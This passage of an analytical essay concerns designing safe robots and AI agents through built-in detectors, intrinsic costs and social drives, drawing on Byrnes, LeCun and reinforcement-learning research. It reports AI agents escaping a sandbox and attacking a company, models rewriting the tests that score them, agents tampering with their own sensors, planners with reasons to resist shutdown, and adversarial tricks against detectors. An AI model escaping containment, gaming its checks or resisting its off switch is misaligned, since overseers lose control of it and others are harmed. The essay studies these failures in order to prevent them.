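Even then, a learner that dislikes thinking about suffering can stop thinking about it. Byrnes accepts this objection and lists several ways people avoid sympathy. They can turn their attention elsewhere, or look at someone without seeing them as a person, for instance by focusing on a deformity. They can come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. People who work with trauma victims sometimes burn out and leave, which he takes as a sign that the incentive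 to avoid thinking about suffering is real.

He finds it more puzzling that people ever do attend to a suffering friend. In his explanation, anxiety draws attention back to the problem, love and a general interest in people keep us near them, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. He also thinks people can deceive themselves only so far, because the world model learns by predicting what will happen, and its beliefs don't simply follow whatever feels good. Someone who knows that Sally is miserable can avoid the subject, but usually can't decide to believe that she is happy.

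An engineer could give the home robot a reflex that turns its camera towards a cry and that learning can't change. This would stop the robot from physically looking away, but it would be much harder to stop a large network from making plans that avoid the subject, or from classifying the person who cried as unimportant.

### Cruelty without spite

The most obvious objection to copying human instincts is that the proposed circuit rewards cruelty as readily as kindness. Byrnes's first answer is to make the friendship parameter always positive. He thinks the system would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough.

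He also warns that if the system reads people's emotions through its own, it may be unable to recognise spite without having felt it. He suggests giving the system a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or relying on labelled concepts that don't require it to have the emotion.

Sympathy would be unsafe even in a system without spite. A system that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering might strap everyone to a table and attach them to a heroin drip. People could also manipulate a sympathetic robot by pretending to be upset. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward limits sympathy in people by making them proud to respect what others want. A system with too little sympathy would not act on it, and one with too much would override people's wishes, so he expects some range in between to work, though he doesn't know where it lies.

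### Upbringing and power

People develop their social instincts in human bodies, among other people and over many years. A machine would have a different body, or none, and might learn far faster. Cannell's mechanism explicitly depends on a normal early environment. One reader asked Byrnes whether going months without seeing a human face would weaken the link between a person's own pain and other people's, turning that person into a psychopath. Byrnes replied that his theory makes no firm prediction, because the link might take much longer than that to weaken. Adults can recall events from decades earlier, so their concepts must stay fairly stable after early childhood.

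He accepts that culture matters but thinks genes account for a large part of adult motivation. He therefore plans to study how differences in innate drives produce different personalities, hoping to learn which settings to give a machine. Nearly everyone in such studies grew up among people, so the results can show which drives matter given a human upbringing, but not whether they would work without one.

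Power may be the largest difference. Byrnes explores this problem through an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest largely because they can imagine being caught. A vastly more capable system could find lies that nobody would detect, and one that craved admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the imagined opinion of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only with the right training and drives.

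His idea for bringing that about comes from his own scruples about honesty. He traces them to a dislike of feeling confused, which grew into pride in explaining things clearly and truthfully. A system with the same dislike and the social drives might develop the same pride. He would have it study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, without acting on its conclusions itself. He hasn't settled whether to freeze the system's learned reactions or keep updating them throughout its life, but he now mostly favours updating, as happens in people. This is currently his favourite plan. He says he hates it and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse to him.

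## Built-in detectors and safe behaviour

Byrnes's plan depends on unfinished research. The home robot's manufacturer has the more modest aim of stopping the robot from injuring its owner or wrecking itself. The manufacturer can use a detector to trigger a *reflex* that overrides the robot's learned behaviour, to apply a *penalty* that lowers its reward, or to teach it the concept of danger, as in the test kitchen.

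| Use of the detector | What it protects against in the home | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | An arm that keeps pressing on someone's hand, or a pot falling towards the camera | The first moments of a blow, and harm that involves no contact |
| Penalty | Habits that often end in a crash, such as rushing past a crowded shelf | Accidents too rare to affect learning, and risks that a larger reward outweighs |
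| Teacher of "danger" | A pot that hasn't started to fall | Dangers that never set off the detector during training |

### Reflexes and the limits on contact

Factories already rely on robots with built-in safety reflexes. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. The Robot Report reports that the revision took nearly eight years. The new edition includes an older specification for collaborative robots, which work beside people. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the standard allows this in three ways: a person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can monitor its speed and its distance from people, or it can limit its power and force so that contact is acceptable. Robots that limit their force usually work without safety fences.

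Monitoring distance is difficult in a small room. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to brake. The person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm moves 25, so the robot has to start reacting when they are still 89 centimetres apart. In a kitchen somebody is often closer than that, so the robot would spend much of the day standing still.

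A limit on contact force is largely a limit on speed. Picture the arm and a person's hand as two masses, *M* and *m*, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the energy of the approach, which gives a peak force of

*F* = *v*√(μ*k*), where μ = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*).

An arm moving at 1 metre per second hits a hand with a peak force of 200 newtons if the arm behaves like a 5-kilogram mass, the hand weighs 0.6 kilograms and the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre. The force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first contact. With the settings used earlier, the robot's torque detector would fire after about 2.5 milliseconds, and no household arm can then stop before the force peaks. The reflex therefore barely softens the first blow, though it can prevent the arm from pinning the hand against the worktop afterwards. To keep the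 force below 140 newtons, the manufacturer has to hold the arm below 0.7 metres per second whenever a hand might be in the way.

The reaction also has to suit the contact. In 2016, the roboticists Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin described an arm with graded "pain" reflexes. After a light contact the arm drew back smoothly and then returned, after a stronger one it drew back faster and further, and after a severe one it went limp to avoid doing more damage. Going limp is sensible for an empty arm, but one holding a pan of boiling water would drop it. An arm that pulls away from a hot stove could also hit a child standing behind it, so the robot needs to check the space it is about to move into.

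A reflex of this kind does not respond to harm the robot causes without touching anyone. The home robot could leave the gas on, hand its owner the wrong pills or knock a pot onto her foot without exceeding any force limit. ISO 10218 would not apply to a home robot in any case, since its part on installation covers "industrial robot applications and robot cells", according to the title of DIN's *ISO 10218-2* (2025). A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

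### Intrinsic fear

A penalty acts earlier than a reflex because it changes what the robot chooses to do. The obvious penalty subtracts a large number from the reward after every crash. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed why this can fail with *deep Q-networks*, which learn to estimate *Q*, the total future reward to expect after each possible action. Such a network trains on a store of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid crashes, few remain in the store, so it gradually forgets about them and starts crashing again.

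Their remedy is a second network, the fear model *F*, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. After a catastrophe, the program files the last few states before it in a "danger" store, which it keeps, and files the earlier states as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each store. The first network then learns towards the target

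*y* = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ*F*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and λ sets the strength of the fear.

Suppose the home robot can fetch a jug in two ways. Reaching under the overhanging pot has an expected future reward of 1 and a fear score of 0.9, while going round has an expected future reward of 0.8 and a fear score of 0.05. With λ at 0.5 and no immediate reward, the targets are 0.55 and 0.775, so the robot goes round. If reaching under the pot had an expected future reward of 1.5, its target would be 1.05 and the robot would take the risk. The penalty discourages dangerous actions, but a large enough expected reward can outweigh it.

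Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also inflates the scores. If only one state in a thousand normally comes shortly before a crash, a state with average risk gets a score of 0.5, and one with a risk of 1 per cent gets 0.91. This makes rare dangers easier to see, but a designer who read the score as a probability would overestimate most risks.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, an agent that follows an accurate fear model loses at most λε of average reward. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1 per cent, that limit is 0.005. But they used λ = 40 in one experiment, and for the same ε the limit would be 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1.

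In that experiment, an agent received more reward the higher it climbed on a hill but died if it went over the edge. Ordinary networks learned to stay on the hill but later walked off it again. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a fear radius of 5 steps often gave the warning too late to keep the pole from falling, so the researchers used 20. Replaying catastrophes more often worked less well than intrinsic fear.

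The results on video games were mixed. In Asteroids, the fearful agents scored more and died less often than the ordinary agents. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the fearful agents quickly learned to score, while the ordinary agents never scored at all. In Seaquest, the fearful agents scored more but died about as often as the ordinary ones. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have traded lives for points, as the robot would if the jug were valuable enough.

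Intrinsic fear suits the home robot because the designer only needs to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, which a crash detector can do. But the robot must first have some crashes to learn from. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to replace these crashes with examples. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the road ended the attempt without penalty. They first gave a memory network 38 short image sequences that approached the road and 38 that did not. During training, the agent lost reward whenever its last few views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

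An agent without fear lasted 115 steps on average, out of a maximum of 150. Fearful agents lasted 129 steps with a low fear threshold, 135 with a middle one and 108 with a high one. But their average reward from the task never exceeded 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. Fear kept some agents out of the road a little longer, but almost none made progress on the task. Sanchez and colleagues describe their agent as able to solve the task, which seems overstated given these rewards.

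### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun's design gives a built-in penalty a much larger role. The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, by LeCun (2022), describes an agent that uses a learned world model to predict what its actions would lead to, then picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = intrinsic cost(*s*) + critic(*s*).

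The *intrinsic cost* is a formula for immediate discomfort that neither learning nor outsiders may change. It covers things like damage to the agent and the violation of hard-coded rules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The *critic* is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In the robot's case, the intrinsic cost would rise when a pot hit its arm, and the critic would learn to predict that rise while the pot was still on the shelf. The intrinsic cost and the critic closely resemble Byrnes's fixed circuit and short-term predictor.

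Unlike with intrinsic fear, the agent evaluates its actions before it takes them. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that it can work out the cost of a plan without acting in reality. If the world model already predicts that a nudged pot falls, the robot could avoid nudging it without ever having had a crash. This protection depends on the world model's predictions being accurate. A robot whose world model wrongly expects a toddler to stay on the sofa will assign no cost to a fast swing of its arm.

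LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include excessive force, extreme heat and low battery, and the designer knows which input carries each of these signals. He also suggests costs for human pain and rewards for human joy. No sensor measures those, so the intrinsic cost, which is a fixed formula, would have to read them from the agent's learned world model. This raises Turner's problem of information inaccessibility.

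In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes criticises the design, objecting first to its self-protective costs. A capable planner with a cost for an empty battery has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it from charging, and a cost for pain gives it a similar reason to control anyone who might damage it. Byrnes thinks many people make good colleagues despite feeling hunger and pain because they have other motives, such as kindness, that the machine would lack. The objection matters little for a home robot that plans a few seconds ahead, but it is serious for a system that can plan for years and understands what the off switch does.

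Byrnes's second objection concerns the costs that are supposed to make the agent kind. In his thought experiment, a company pays people to rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful or in pain. It trains a network on the ratings, freezes it and installs it as part of the intrinsic cost. Both this network and the critic will encounter scenes unlike any in their training. The agent also searches for whatever lowers its cost, so it tends to find cases that the frozen network gets wrong. For example, it discovers that watching films of happy people lowers its cost, then edits the films until some odd texture lowers it even further.

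The plan is still at an early stage. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models. The company hopes to use them in factories, robots and health care, but LeCun said in June that this would not happen next year. LeCun's April slides (2026) list "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems he wants, and in a statement reposted by Conffab, the company promises planning "subject to safety guardrails". These aims leave open Byrnes's question of what to write in the intrinsic cost. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes still called the design of a suitable reward an unsolved problem.

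### Guardrails and maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI companies give their systems "maternal instincts". He expects AI to become more intelligent than people and doubts that people could keep it submissive. *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (The Decoder) reports that his model is a mother who lets her baby guide her although she is far more capable. On this view, people would be safer as the AI's baby than as its boss, because a mother is more likely to protect her baby than to feel threatened by it. Fortune (2025) gives a similar account. Hinton said at the time that he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

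LeCun replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. In the reply, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he calls for hard-wiring AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, with many simple rules below them. The Decoder gives two of these rules: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

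The simple rules are the easiest to build. The robot can read the speed of its arm from its joint sensors, and a trained classifier can detect when a person is close. Distance monitoring on factory robots already comes close to the rule about swinging arms, and it works without any concept of a person if the robot slows down for every nearby object. But a joint sensor cannot detect submission or empathy, and these also conflict with Hinton's picture, since a mother who always obeyed her toddler would endanger it.

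LeCun adds that parental instincts extend beyond one's own offspring, so people also protect and befriend helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. An AI system's maternal instincts would have to extend to people in a similar way, because people are not its offspring. In animals, the instincts extend this way because the detectors that trigger them are rather crude, and other animals exploit those detectors.

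### Imitations that beat the real thing

Reed warblers feed any chick that begs in their nest. A cuckoo chick throws out the warblers' own young, then calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers bring it as much food as they would bring several chicks. The biologist Niko Tinbergen had studied simpler cases in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill to get food, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher ignored its own egg and tried to sit on a giant artificial one.

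Biologists call such objects *supernormal stimuli*. They work because the detector's response keeps growing as some feature becomes more extreme, and natural selection did not add an upper limit because no egg was ever that large. This causes little trouble when a detector makes the home robot retreat, because the robot should still retreat from an image that grows unusually fast. Detectors that reward the robot are riskier. If the robot earns reward from the width of its owner's smile, a poster of a huge grin could earn it more reward than the owner does, and a robot that can draw might make such posters to get that reward.

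The manufacturer can cap the detector's output so that nothing scores higher than an ordinary smile. It can also require a second cue, such as a voice from the same direction. Cannell proposes letting the learned concept replace the detector, as happens when a chick comes to prefer its own mother to other large moving objects. None of these removes the problem for a learner that is good at searching. A cap stops the poster from scoring higher than the owner, but the poster can still score as high, and it is always in the room.

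### Dangers that trigger nothing

In March 1937, natural gas leaked beneath a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing nearly 300 pupils and teachers. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it. Texas then required gas companies to add a strong-smelling chemical, and other governments did the same. People have no innate detector for methane, but they do have one for foul smells, which the added chemical triggers when gas leaks.

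The home robot has more blind spots than a person. It can't smell the gas, and carbon monoxide, a wet floor, a hot hob and the wrong pills do not loom or make a noise. Sanchez and colleagues make the same point about poisonous plants and fast roads, which give no gradual warning as an agent approaches harm. A predictor that learns from the crash detector will not learn to flag these dangers, just as it did not learn to flag a pot above a laundry basket.

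The simplest remedy is to add more sensors, and a gas sensor costs little. People can also mark the danger itself, as they did by adding an odorant to natural gas after the New London explosion. A pharmacy could put a radio tag on medicines that a robot must not handle, and the robot's fixed circuit could respond to the tag even if the robot had no concept of medicine. Both remedies work only if someone thinks of the danger beforehand. The robot has to learn about other dangers from people's warnings, as a child learns about poisonous berries.

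### Alarms that teach the robot to stay away

A false alarm from a reflex briefly delays the robot, but if the same alarm feeds into a penalty, it can permanently change the robot's behaviour. Sanchez and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that judged danger from single images instead of short sequences. The earlier method gave a small penalty at every step, even in safe places, so the agent's best strategy would have been to end the attempt as quickly as possible. It lasted 61 steps on average, about half as long as an agent with no fear.

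Something similar could happen in a busy home. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.05 per minute for tidying up, but children running past keep its fear score at about 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the fear penalty is 0.1 per minute, so the net reward is −0.05 per minute for tidying and zero for sitting in a cupboard. The robot would learn to stay in the cupboard, where it would get no more evidence about the children. Byrnes explains a decades-long fear of garden spiders in the same way.

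The manufacturer can subtract the household's normal level of alarm from the penalty, so that only unusual danger is penalised. It can also have staff or the owner show the robot that a situation is safe, giving it an override it would otherwise never get. Raising the threshold also helps, but in the pavement experiment agents with the highest threshold had shorter lives than agents with no fear. Sanchez and colleagues warn against using their method in critical infrastructure for this reason. They also warn that unbalanced examples could bias the agent against a group of people. If everyone who dropped pots in the test kitchen was a young man, the robot might learn to keep away from them.

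### Deceiving the detector

Fish have a very fast reflex that turns them away from a sudden disturbance in the water. The tentacled snake of South-East Asia uses this reflex when it hunts. In 2009 the biologist Kenneth Catania reported that just before it strikes, the snake twitches part of its body on the far side of the fish, which usually makes the fish turn towards the snake's jaws. A fixed reaction is predictable, so anyone who knows it can exploit it.

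Machines have the same weakness. In 2015, researchers in South Korea brought down drones by playing sounds at their gyroscopes' resonant frequency. In 2020, a team in Israel made a car's driver-assistance system slow the car by projecting an image of a person onto the road. A group in Belgium showed in 2019 that a widely used network for finding people could fail to detect someone holding a printed, brightly coloured square in front of their body. A robot that relied on such a network to decide when to slow its arm would not slow it for that person.

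In most households, a burglar with a projector is a small risk, and a robot is more likely to be fooled by a cartoon on the television. The best defence against both is to combine detectors that measure different physical quantities. For example, a projected ball can grow in the camera image, but it produces no echo in an ultrasonic distance sensor. However, if the robot requires both sensors to agree before it reacts, an attacker can suppress the reaction by fooling only one. The robot can instead require agreement only before a violent movement, such as jumping back, and slow its arm when either sensor detects an approaching object.

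### An agent that tampers with its own sensors

An agent can also deceive itself. In 2011, the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", which it can program to alter its observations before they reach it. They argued that an ideal agent that maximises reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward at all times. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would also use the box, as would one that tries to predict its observations, since it could make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks new knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, because it would learn nothing new from a box it had programmed itself.

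Their argument is about idealised agents, but a simple learner can arrive at a similar result by trial and error. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of short video clips as feedback. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the judges. The researchers added thick lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth. The language model in the experiment by Ward and colleagues (2026) went further, because it could rewrite the test that scored its answers.

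The home robot has many opportunities to block its own detectors. If every loud crash reduces its reward, it can avoid all of these losses by pushing a cushion against its microphone. LeCun's rule that nothing may alter the intrinsic cost does not prevent this, because the cushion changes only the input to the formula. Reflexes create a weaker incentive of the same kind, since a robot that loses reward each time a reflex interrupts its work has a reason to cover its electronic skin. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods can ignore such interruptions, and that others need only small changes to do so.

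An engineer can make tampering harder by checking the sensors. The robot could play a faint tone through its speaker every minute and stop if the microphone doesn't pick it up. A clever enough robot would leave a gap in the cushion for the tone, so the engineer could also score plans by their effects on the kitchen instead of on the microphone. The predictor from the test kitchen reads the concept "pot about to fall" from the robot's model of the scene, so the concept stays active when the microphone is muffled. This protection lasts only while the predictor keeps learning from the factory recordings. If it also learns from experience at home, it will learn from a month of silent crashes that falling pots are harmless.

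### Agents that act through text and software

Many of the most capable AI agents have no body. They write code, run commands and send messages, and no sensor detects an impact when they do damage. Harm done through software has no common physical measure like the energy of a blow. The same command can delete a company's only backup or clear out old temporary files, and a message that ruins someone may be shorter than an encouraging one.

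A fixed program can detect some crude proxies, such as a command that can't be undone, a connection to an unfamiliar address, a large outflow of data or repeated attempts to open files without permission. It can respond by blocking the action, as a reflex, or by applying a penalty during training. The nearest equivalent of a safety fence is a *sandbox*, a closed environment that is supposed to keep an agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

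In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said such incidents are "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did what people had asked, and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

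LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher has also criticised AI laboratories' understanding of security. But a sandbox is a hard-wired guardrail, and its failure at a leading company shows how difficult it is to write one that a capable agent can't get past. LeCun's own design would depend on many such guardrails. In his April slides, he also says that agents based on language models cannot imagine the effects of their actions, which is hard to reconcile with a coordinated break-in.

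Much simpler detectors might have caught the incident early. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, so a counter set to fire at the first message would have caught the incident at the start, if someone had placed it on the channel the agents found. METR also concluded that the attack seemed to aim mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. An agent that investigates its scorer has not gone as far as one that uses Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but it is studying the part of its world that it would need to alter.

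The most encouraging evidence for text agents comes from using a detector in training. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, a monitor that recognised only one of three ways of cheating was enough to isolate all three, so it picked out a broader tendency than it could detect. However, the three methods were variations on one trick in one kind of puzzle, and they had more in common than deleting a backup has with sending a cruel message. In software, the designer has to find out which harms a learner treats as alike before relying on a detector for one harm to cover the others.
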